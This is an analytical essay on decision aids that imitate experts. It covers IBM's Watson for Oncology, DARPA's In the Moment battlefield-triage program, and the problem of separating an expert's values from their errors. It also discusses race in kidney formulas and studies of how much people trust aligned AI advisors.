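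A few researchers looked at outcomes. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched the program's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. The matching group had fewer advanced cancers, but a large difference remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage. Wu and colleagues report two studies of colorectal cancer with similar results.

This is weaker evidence for the program than it looks. About half of the patients in the non-matching group received SOX, and Tian and colleagues cite research that found SOX similarly safe and effective. If those patients did as well as the matching group, the gap would mean that the other half survived only about two months on average. More likely, the two groups differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

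In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Dutch researchers proposed a finer measure that would score the program's advice against the national guideline on a scale from −2 to +2. The score would distinguish a trivial difference between drugs from a dangerous one, but it would still depend on the guideline being right.

### STAT's second investigation and the end of the product

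In 2017 STAT had criticized IBM for selling the program without any trial of its effect on patients, and for letting hospitals misunderstand it. A doctor in Florida was telling patients that the program amounted to a worldwide consultation. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of IBM's health division, said that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later claimed that she had meant Watson in general. Andrew Norden, a former IBM executive, compared demanding a trial to demanding one for parachutes. The comparison is poor because the outcome of jumping without a parachute is obvious, whereas oncologists already had treatments to offer and often disagreed about which was best.

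A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on slides that Norden, a co-author of the Manipal study, had presented inside the company in mid-2017. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* reports that, according to the documents, IBM had designed studies to produce favorable results, and one or two doctors had trained the program on a small number of invented cases. STAT had earlier counted a couple of dozen trainers, so there may have been one or two for each type of cancer. If so, the training included few colleagues' opinions to offset any one doctor's habits.

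In one example from the slides, the program recommended a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed such errors came from testing, not from advice about real patients. Morris (2018) also reported in *Fortune* that no patients were harmed. IBM disputed that the account was accurate or up to date and pointed to 11 software releases in the previous year. Testing is meant to find such errors, but IBM was already selling the program when Norden presented the slides.

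The hospital also defended the invented cases. It said that it had started with real patients, but that old records reflect old standards of care and invented cases can include more treatments. This is a reasonable argument, but using invented cases meant that the trainers' opinions no longer had to match what anyone had done for an actual patient.

Keeping the program current was difficult either way. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation had changed the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week. Doctors could not update the program that quickly because they had to add both the new literature and new cases. Training it on seven types of cancer had taken nearly six years.

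By the summer of 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. IBM had withdrawn Watson for Oncology by 2021, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health data and software business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

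### What better technology would have changed

Some of these problems came from the technology of the time. A nurse at the Florida hospital spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into the program. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, found that teaching a machine to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected. MD Anderson shelved the project after spending $60 million. A current language model can read these records and look up the latest guideline.

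Improving the machine would not have fixed the choice of whom to copy. A more accurate copy of the New York specialists would still have recommended a regimen that Korean insurance did not cover, and would have weighed American studies just as heavily in Copenhagen. A hospital can account for unavailable drugs by giving the program a local list, and IBM did offer customization. It is harder to adjust judgments about how far to trust a foreign trial or how aggressively to treat a 75-year-old, because someone at the hospital first has to decide what those judgments should be.

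Customizing Watson also made it less useful to the hospitals best able to do so. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. Nan Chen, who ran its Watson program, said doctors there had little interest in being told what they had just taught the machine. This would be less of a problem for DARPA's colonel, who wants a copy that can act when the colonel is absent.

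Chen was much more enthusiastic about a hospital that his company mostly owned in the capital of Mongolia. It had no cancer specialists, and its doctors followed the program's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Without the program, those patients would have seen a generalist with little or no cancer training, so a distant specialist's judgment may well have been an improvement if the drugs were available. But how often doctors follow the program doesn't measure whether their patients do better.

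## Which of an expert's habits are values and which are errors

When doctors in South Korea treated colon cancer patients over 70 differently from what Watson for Oncology recommended, they may have cared more about sparing frail people a harsh treatment. They may also have underestimated how much the treatment would help. An aid could reasonably copy the first habit, which reflects a value, but copying the second would repeat a mistake. Anyone who builds an aid to match an expert therefore needs a way to tell values from errors.

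### Treating one's own unit first

DARPA's In the Moment programme measures tendencies such as affiliation focus. McVay and colleagues define this as how far someone prioritises patients by their degree of association with that person's own military unit. The programme's decision aids can reproduce this tendency.

Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) appears to forbid such a preference. It permits "only urgent medical reasons" to justify priority in treatment, and it bars armed forces from discriminating against the wounded by sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy clearly breaks this rule. If the two are equally hurt, the medic still has to treat one of them first, but has no urgent medical reason to choose either.

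The British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran trials with DARPA's methods in October 2025. Its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* limits affiliation focus to ties between patients, giving the example of whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background "with all injuries being comparable". This tendency is much milder than the one McVay and colleagues define. Even so, a medic who breaks the tie against a patient for being an enemy comes close to discriminating by nationality.

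The programme measures these tendencies mainly because it expects people to trust an aid that shares their own. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* selects attributes that published research and interviews with triage experts had linked to trust and decision-making. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), a podcast episode that included the programme's advisers on ethics and law, leaves open whether AI should reflect the morals of trustworthy people. These are good reasons to measure affiliation focus, such as the colonel's preference for comrades, but they do not show that an aid should have it.

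The programme's researchers have also described favouritism in very different terms. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* treats favouring one's own group as unfair. In *DecisionFlow*'s prompts for the same attribute, a fair decision puts objective need ahead of affiliation. However, the prompt for low fairness describes priorities that reflect the "unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine.

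Ethicists also disagree about how to break a tie. Bobier and Hurst's *Battlefield Triage* (2024) considers a physician who has time to stabilise only one of two soldiers, a compatriot and an enemy with similar gunshot wounds to the abdomen. Opponents of favouritism argue that people are morally equal, so only medical need and urgency should count. Michael Gross, whom Bobier and Hurst discuss, argues that fellow soldiers owe one another special care, as friends and relatives do, and that this may hold even when the enemy is worse hurt. Bobier and Hurst think the physician cannot avoid blame but that solidarity is a good enough reason to treat the compatriot, though their argument covers only cases where the wounds are equal.

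Another argument for treating one's own side first is that it may help win the war. Wiggins (2026) describes "reverse triage", in which medics first treat the soldiers who can return to duty soonest, on the theory that a quick victory will heal the most people. Bobier and Hurst note that militaries have adopted guidelines for reverse triage over the objections of medical organisations. A written protocol can therefore depart from medical need as much as a loyal colonel does.

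Suppose the colonel's records show that comrades usually went first. The colonel may be loyal to them, may be following reverse triage, or may wrongly believe that they are more likely to survive. An aid trained on the records would put comrades first in all three cases, though only the false belief is clearly a mistake.

### Many motives fit the same decisions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot show which of an expert's habits are values and which are errors. The paper models a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

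Suppose, for example, that the chest-pain doctor who refers fewer women is, ignoring lapses, referring men whose true risk of an emergency is above 9.1% and women whose true risk is above 18.2%. A man with a 12% risk then goes to hospital, while a woman with the same risk goes home.

One explanation is that the doctor counts a missed emergency as ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%, but believes that women's risk is half what it really is. A woman's real risk then has to reach 18.2% before the doctor thinks it is 9.1%. Alternatively, the doctor may know every risk exactly but count a missed emergency as only 4.5 times worse than an unnecessary referral when the patient is a woman, which gives a threshold of 1/5.5, also 18.2%. The table lists three more, stranger explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's proof allows.

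| What the doctor wants | How the doctor reasons | What an aid that served these wants would do for a woman at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid harm, with a ratio of 10 for everyone | Halves women's risk by mistake | Refer her |
| To avoid harm, with a ratio of 10 for men and 4.5 for women | Makes no mistakes | Send her home |
| To cause as much harm as possible | Halves women's risk and always picks the option that serves the goal worst | Send her home |
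| To make exactly these decisions, for their own sake | Makes no mistakes | Send her home |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed list of decisions | Anything |

All five doctors would make the same decision about every possible patient, so watching them for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Among theories that fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to generate the doctor's decisions, and it then needs only a few more lines to specify that the doctor wants nothing, or wants only to make those decisions. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest. The program for the malicious doctor is only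 slightly longer than the one for the well-meaning doctor, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward function and another to the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of a person's biases is. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is so complicated that the shortest program for generating it might well use the person's real goals and biases. Even then, we could not use simplicity to tell whether the doctor underestimates women's risk or cares less about women, because each explanation adds one number for women, and the two numbers are about equally simple.

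*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two people would leave exactly the same records but want different things, any method that uses only the records must be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. A method that always attributes the records to a false belief is always wrong about the doctor who cares less about women, while a coin toss is wrong about each doctor half the time. More records of the same kind do not reduce this error, but a reliable statement from the person, an experiment or a justified assumption can.

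### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that they did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Researchers who try to recover an expert's values have to write such assumptions down.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. In the simplest version, the observer knows each patient's true risk, and the doctor makes the best possible decisions given some ratio of how bad it is to miss a heart attack to how bad it is to treat someone unnecessarily. The observer can infer that ratio from the risk at which the doctor starts treating. Borderline cases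 reveal this threshold quickly, while obvious ones don't help, because any competent doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack. If 2% of patients fall within each percentage point of risk around the threshold, about 185 decisions are enough to locate it to within one point with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 9.1%, that puts the ratio between about 9 and 11.

Laidlaw and Russell suggest checking for unfairness by running the analysis separately for each group of patients. For the chest-pain doctor, this would give a ratio of 10 for men and 4.5 for women. The difference could reflect prejudice, but the figures would be the same if the doctor cared equally about everyone and underestimated women's risk.

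The method can also allow for a doctor who ignores some information or gives it the wrong weight. An observer who assumed a single ratio for all patients, and allowed for a mistake about the patient's sex, would conclude that the doctor made such a mistake and had a ratio between 4.5 and 10. Both analyses use the same decisions, so the observer's assumption determines whether the doctor seems prejudiced or mistaken.

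Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that a weaker assumption is enough to identify some mistakes. If judges could care about anything, every pattern of bail decisions would fit some set of values, so Rambachan assumes that some traits affect only a judge's estimate of risk. A judge may care about a defendant's race in itself, for example, but not about a record of missed court dates. A judge who releases high-risk defendants and jails lower-risk ones of the same race must then be making a mistake, whatever the judge's priorities.

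Rambachan used other judges' decisions to set limits on the unknown risk among jailed defendants, and found that at least 20% of the New York judges studied made systematic mistakes. These judges reacted too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants. This result is more robust than the one Kleinberg and colleagues reached with New York data, because their comparison assumed that all judges had the same priorities.

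Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made these mistakes did at least as well as leaving the judges in charge, no matter how Rambachan weighed jailing people against missed court dates. Replacing them everywhere did worse under some weightings. One would expect this if some of the judges' departures from the algorithm reflected useful knowledge or defensible priorities.

The same test would catch a doctor who referred some women at 10% risk and sent others home at 15%. But it could not show that the gap between women and men is a mistake unless someone first made the moral decision, an easy one in this case, that a patient's sex must not affect how much her emergency matters.

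The clinic could also collect evidence that hospital records lack. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2021) shows in theory and in experiments that researchers who overlook false beliefs will mistake them for prejudice. Its remedies include asking people what they believe and giving them accurate information. If the doctor estimates a woman's risk at 6% when it is 12%, a false belief is at least part of the cause. The clinic could then show the doctor the follow-up figures. A doctor who was simply misinformed should start referring more women. One who carries on as before either cares less about women's emergencies or has some motive for disbelieving the figures.

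The way a person reaches a decision can also help distinguish values from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who stays in against a confident opponent named Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. She stays in either way, but whether she studied her cards or Bob can help show which she wanted. Similarly, if the doctor wrote "probably anxiety" on the charts of the women who went home, that suggests a mistaken belief about risk, although doctors can also write such notes to justify a decision already made.

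Some researchers infer what people want and what mistakes they make at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that does this for simulated people who have false beliefs or give too much weight to immediate rewards. When the program had only a few actions to learn from, several explanations often fitted them. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that biases can even make it easier to infer what people want, because a bias that the observer understands leaves a recognisable pattern. But an observer who wrongly assumes that people are rational can do worse than one who learns nothing from their behaviour. To apply such methods to the chest-pain doctor, someone would still have to specify which biases are plausible.

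### Errors in protocols

Protocols also contain errors, such as those in American formulas for kidney function. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For more than two decades, the standard formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result. The version published in 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

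*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains how this could delay a transplant. Patients in the United States can start building up waiting time once their kidney function falls below 20. If the laboratory recorded a patient as Black, an estimate of 18 became 20.9, and the patient had to become sicker before the waiting time began. In June 2022, on the advice of a task force of kidney specialists, the national transplant network required hospitals to use a formula without race for new patients.

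Black patients already on the kidney transplant waiting list later had a chance to regain lost waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible patients at one hospital. The hospital credited 109 of them with additional waiting time, 2.7 years on average. Another 104 had no laboratory record showing when they would have qualified, 26 had already had a transplant, and nine had died. The error was easy to find because the formula was written down, but correcting the formula did not undo the error's effects.

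The adjustment was originally an attempt to fit the evidence, because Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, tested both versions against direct measurements. The old one typically overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 points and the new one underestimated it by 3.6, so the change mostly reversed the direction of the error for these patients. An overestimate can delay a transplant and an underestimate can bring it forward, so the case for the new formula rests partly on a judgment about which error is worse.

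Until the transplant network removed race in 2024, the index that American hospitals use to rank donated kidneys scored those from Black donors as worse. According to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, the share of Black donors' kidneys that hospitals used rose from 66.9% to 71.5% over the following year, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

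The share of Black donors' kidneys that hospitals used rose overall but fell within every band of the index. The new scores had moved many of these kidneys into better bands, where hospitals use a larger share of those they are offered. The number in the worst band fell from 1,519 to 770. Comparing two years cannot show how much of the overall rise was due to the new scores, but it does suggest that surgeons had been responding to the score as well as to the kidney itself.

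A protocol may also leave out something that matters. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on X-rays using a scale from the 1950s. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and doctors could easily have attributed the extra pain to stress or another cause outside the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues studied 4,172 people with or at risk of knee arthritis. Black participants were in severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for participants overall.

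Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and other participants, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The improvements were similar but smaller for the gaps by income and education, according to slides from the National Academies. Among patients in severe pain, using the network's measure in place of the radiologists' would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery.

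This is strong evidence that the X-rays showed causes of pain that the grading scale missed. An aid trained to match the radiologists' grades would have missed them too, even if every radiologist had applied the scale perfectly. If a surgeon refused to operate on a painful knee because its grade was mild, the refusal might have looked like a value, such as caution about needless surgery, but it would have been based on a poor measurement. The study does not show that an operation would have relieved the pain, and more than half of the gap remains unexplained.

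### Four tests for a habit

Before copying an expert's habit, a hospital can ask whether the expert endorses it after seeing it in the records, applies it consistently to equivalent cases, and could defend it to the patient, and whether it improves outcomes. The table gives the likely answers for four habits.

| Habit | Endorsed when shown | Stable | Defensible to the patient | Improves outcomes |
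|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing one decision in five on the same chart | No | No | No | No |
| Referring fewer women than men at equal risk | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| Referring patients at 12% risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the cost ratio |
| Treating a comrade before an equally wounded enemy | Perhaps | Probably | To the comrade, but hardly to the enemy | One soldier gets treatment either way |

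If the aim is to copy an expert's values, it makes sense to ask the expert which habits reflect them, and the chest-pain doctor might well be appalled by the figures for men and women. But people's views of their own habits are unreliable, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, and other research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

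An expert may endorse a habit because of a false belief, such as that chest pain in women is usually anxiety. A colonel who knows the Geneva rule may disown a loyalty that would still affect their decisions. Experts give more useful answers if they see the follow-up figures before taking a position, as in the experiments by Bohren and colleagues.

Checking for stability works well for removing lapses, but a consistent bias will pass, as would the imaginary doctor's habit of sending every farmer for an angiogram. A genuine value may fail, because a medic can have good reasons to treat similar casualties differently as a battle goes on. The test also requires someone to decide which cases are equivalent. A man and a woman at 12% risk are equivalent only if sex should not matter, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

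Requiring doctors to defend their decisions to the patient would stop many of the worst habits, since a doctor could hardly tell a patient that she was going home because she is a woman. This test resembles the standard favoured by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that nobody affected could reasonably reject a norm. But patients can accept a false reason. A woman who hears that her risk is 6% may go home satisfied when it is really 12%. The test also gives little help when every choice wrongs someone, as Bobier and Hurst believe is true of the two wounded soldiers. A coin toss would be easier to defend to both soldiers, but a commander might object that it does nothing for the war effort.

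Outcomes are the best check on mistakes about facts. If the women a doctor narrowly decides to send home have emergencies more often than the equivalent men, the doctor is applying a different standard to women. But *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) points out that such tests pick up bias from both prejudice and false stereotypes, so the result doesn't show which is the cause. The tests also miss discrimination based on accurate averages. A judge who jails more members of one group because that group does miss court more often will pass, although many people would think this unfair to those who would have turned up.

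Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. Reverse triage may strengthen an army but lower the survival rate of its most badly wounded soldiers. A study that measured only one of these effects would make the answer look clearer than it is.

In many cases, though, the hospital does not need to know whether a habit is a value or an error. If it would refuse to favour men even for a doctor who sincerely valued them more, it can use accurate risks and one threshold for both sexes without examining the doctor's motives. Similarly, the Geneva rule forbids a colonel from treating a comrade ahead of an enemy who needs care more urgently, even if the colonel's loyalty to the unit is a considered value.

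Some habits, such as sparing patients over 70 a harsh treatment, would be acceptable if they reflected the doctors' values, so it matters whether they come from error instead. For these habits, the hospital should first compare the doctors' estimates of benefit and harm with earlier patients' outcomes, and show the doctors where they were wrong. If the doctors still preferred the milder treatment, an aid could reasonably copy them, unless the patient wanted the harsher one.

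## Whether people trust an aid that decides as they do, and whether they should

An aid that copies a hospital's considered priorities helps patients only if people there are willing to use it. DARPA built the In the Moment programme on the theory that people will delegate decisions to a machine that decides much as they would. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a planned test that would score how closely an algorithm matches a person and measure how much the match contributes to that person's willingness to delegate. Such a test measures trust but not the quality of the aid's decisions.

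### The In the Moment experiments

In the simplest experiment, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians with no medical training whom they would treat in four short scenarios. The participants then saw what a simulated decision-maker had done in similar scenarios and rated how much they trusted it. For example, if a participant had chosen to treat a child, the decision-maker's choice counted as a match if it treated a different child with a different injury, but not if it treated the other casualty.

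Participants trusted a decision-maker slightly more when it made the same choice they did. The correlation between matching choices and trust was 0.22 among the 45 participants from a crowd-work site and 0.15 among the 218 from Reddit. In a fuller analysis, a match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. At that ratio, if half of the participants would give at least a certain rating to a decision-maker that chose differently, about 65% would give it to one that chose the same.

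Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw an explanation of each choice. Leaving out the explanation lowered trust less among people who agreed with the decision-maker than among people who disagreed, though that difference could easily be chance. These estimates don't support the study's conclusion that explanations helped most when people already agreed.

In the first structured trial with professionals, Cohn and colleagues measured two attributes, saving the most lives and quality of life, in 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They then showed the participants decisions made by AI systems, which were presented as anonymous decision-makers. Alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

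A trial this small would usually miss a weak effect, though. If the true correlation were 0.22 and each person gave one rating, 32 people would produce a significant result less than a quarter of the time. Several ratings per person would raise that chance somewhat. Cohn and colleagues attribute the result partly to too few probes and partly to scenarios that left participants unsure how to apply their own priorities.

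For their next study, they added a standard injury-severity score for each casualty and showed participants the options the decision-maker had turned down. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation when the attribute was saving the most lives, but not when it was quality of life. The team then recalculated the alignment scores with its calibration method and found a significant link for both attributes.

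Calibration has a sensible rationale, but the researchers developed it after the old scoring had failed to show the expected result for quality of life, and they tested it on the same answers. A team that keeps revising its scoring until the expected result appears will sometimes find an effect that isn't there. The quality-of-life result therefore needs to be tested on a new sample.

McVay and colleagues later tested a larger military group, using different attributes. They recruited combat medics, nurses and others from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report trust results for 64 of them. They measured each participant's attributes, then had the participant rate aids tuned to the available profiles closest to and furthest from their own, along with an untuned baseline. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the aids matched people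 on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched them on several, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.22 is small. It means that alignment accounted for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in trust. If both measures follow bell curves and someone picks two ratings at random, the better-aligned aid will have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment made no difference. The researchers deliberately used the best and worst matches, so aids that differed less would probably have shown a weaker link.

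But when participants had to choose between the aligned aid and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because some people rate generously and others harshly, which weakens a correlation across people but doesn't affect how one person compares two aids. A small preference can also produce a lopsided vote if most people share it. For a hospital choosing between two aids, the 85% is the more useful figure, but it includes any participants who would rather have made the decision themselves.

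Some participants may have thought they were judging a person. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether the decision-makers were human, and McVay and colleagues do not state whether their participants knew. Withholding this information is a good way to isolate the effect of the decisions. But DARPA's colonel would know that the aid was a machine, and might trust it either less or more than a colleague who made the same choices.

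Other work for the programme had similar findings. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that Amy Summerville and colleagues found both crowd workers and military triage experts more willing to trust an AI, and delegate to it, if they perceived it as deciding the way they would. Summerville's team presented a conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, in May 2025 and published a journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, that October. Perceived similarity is weaker evidence than a measured match, because people may decide that an aid resembles them after they have come to trust it.

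Kitware, which built some of the programme's aids, says the first phase showed that alignment increases trust and willingness to delegate. This fairly describes the direction of the effects, though the effect on ratings was small.

The British trials of October 2025 could provide an independent check, but Dstl's account of them, published in March 2026, includes no results. At bases in Colchester and Brize Norton, Dstl measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. It showed them the decisions of a "medic" that matched or opposed their tendencies, and told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

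### Advisors that share a person's reasons

People who want advice and know it comes from an AI may prefer some disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values. Participants then saw eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision. The table shows each advisor's share of the choices across all eight dilemmas, with sample replies to a parent who puts family first and is wondering whether to take a promotion.

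| What the advisor shares with the person | Sample reply | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Decision only | Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later | 29% |
| Reasons only | Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for them in the long run | 40% |

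Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that shows them an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about. But some participants may have picked the third advisor simply because they agreed with it. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and never asked what the person would do.

The advisor that shared only participants' own reasons lost its lead when participants imagined giving the same advisors a job. For tasks in which an advisor would act alone, such as screening job candidates or replying to a hostile comment, the three were about equally popular. Participants also became more likely to reject all three, doing so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act. Of the 121 participants, 28 never let any advisor act for them.

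These results fit poorly with DARPA's theory, because alignment should matter most when a machine acts alone. But the study doesn't test the theory directly. Every advisor shared something with the participant, so no one had a completely misaligned advisor to avoid. Participants also had to guess how each advisor would handle an unfamiliar task, and the tasks were hypothetical and very different from triage.

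In medicine and war, people do seem to want decision aids that reason in a familiar way. Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans to choose among AI systems described as equally accurate. Most preferred one designed to reason like a thoughtful, informed person when the subject was medical allocation, bail, military targeting or a moral dilemma. The wording probably encouraged this preference, because it described one alternative's reasoning as possibly "unfamiliar or foreign". Because the systems were equally accurate, the survey didn't measure how much accuracy people would give up for familiarity.

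### When shared priorities justify delegation

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes delegation as one of several ways to settle how a decision will be made, along with options such as following a rule. On this view, someone who wonders how far to trust an aid is asking whether it should be given the decision.

Whether to trust an aid depends on more than its priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh how closely an agent's values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are open to it. Trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires almost perfectly matching values, but trusting it with one kind can be the best choice even if its values differ a good deal, because its greater accuracy may outweigh the difference.

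Suppose the chest-pain doctor considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. One aid uses the same ratio but estimates risk poorly. Over 1,000 patients, it misses 12 emergencies and makes 150 unnecessary referrals. A second aid uses a ratio of five but estimates risk more accurately, and it misses 14 emergencies and makes 80 unnecessary referrals. Counting each unnecessary referral as 1 and each missed emergency as 10, as the doctor would, the first aid's errors total 270 and the second's total 220. The doctor should therefore prefer the second aid, even though it gives missed emergencies less weight than the doctor thinks they deserve.

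Participants in the In the Moment experiments couldn't make this comparison, because they saw decisions without outcomes. A medic who sees an aid choose the casualty they would have chosen can't tell whether it has the same priorities or has made the same misjudgement. The injury scores that Cohn and colleagues added would have reduced this problem by giving everyone the same estimate of severity, but a medic in the field may not have them. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) call it essential to evaluate whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted.

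### Agreement and scrutiny

People may also check an aid less carefully when they agree with it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's verdict on whether something in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, along with an explanation. Most of the explanations contained a deliberate flaw. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound explanations.

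People who agreed with the verdict trusted the AI far more (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who agree with a conclusion are less likely to examine the reasoning. But they asked about errors before agreement, so noticing an error may have caused the disagreement. Their result on tone is better evidence of cause because they assigned the tone at random. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors and left their trust about the same.

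If agreement does reduce scrutiny, an aid built to match its user is especially risky, because the user will agree with it most of the time. Explanations could make this worse. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that a plausible explanation fitted to a user's criteria can steer the user's decision even if it is inaccurate. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues from experiments on grave decisions that people tend to trust AI too much, and that an aligned system should estimate this tendency and counter it where necessary. Doing this well might lower the system's trust ratings.

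Physicians also sometimes trust wrong answers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), Yan, Fang and colleagues had three physicians rank three AI systems' answers to 315 cases that required reading an image. One system was OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature and use other tools, and displayed its steps. The others were o3 without the tools and an older model. All three are now long out of date, and even o3 with tools was right in only 35% of cases.

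| System | Ranked first when wrong | Not ranked first when right |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

Yan and colleagues count the first column as over-reliance and the second as aversion to AI. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because the physicians had to rank some answer first even if they distrusted all three, and they could rank a right answer second to another right answer.

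When physicians in the study trusted the reasoning of o3 with tools, their main reason in 45% of cases was that it cited literature or guidelines. An aid can therefore gain a doctor's trust by citing evidence the doctor can check, even if it doesn't decide as that doctor would. This favours a protocol, or at least an aid that can cite one.

### The value of an independent second opinion

An aid with the same blind spots as its user can't catch the user's mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an emergency. A trusted doctor sends 20 of them home and unnecessarily refers 90 of the other 900 patients. An aid that copied the doctor perfectly would make the same 110 mistakes, so it wouldn't help the doctor catch any of them.

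Now suppose the clinic adds an aid that is no better than the doctor but makes unrelated mistakes, and refers every patient whom either of them would refer. The aid catches 16 of the 20 emergencies the doctor misses, so only 4 are sent home. Unnecessary referrals rise from 90 to 171, or about five more for each additional emergency caught. At a ratio of 10 the aid is worth adding, and at a ratio of 5 its benefit and harm roughly balance.

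In practice the doctor's and the machine's mistakes will overlap, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. How much they overlap depends on what the machine learned from. Because the AI system in the Norwegian breast-screening study was not a copy of the radiologists, it could pick out many cancers they had missed.

Clinicians also have to use a second opinion well, which is hard. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which a machine that worked differently from people caught errors they had missed. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. People evidently have trouble knowing when to defer, so a clinic may do better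 with a fixed rule for combining the two opinions, such as referring any patient whom either the clinician or the AI would refer.

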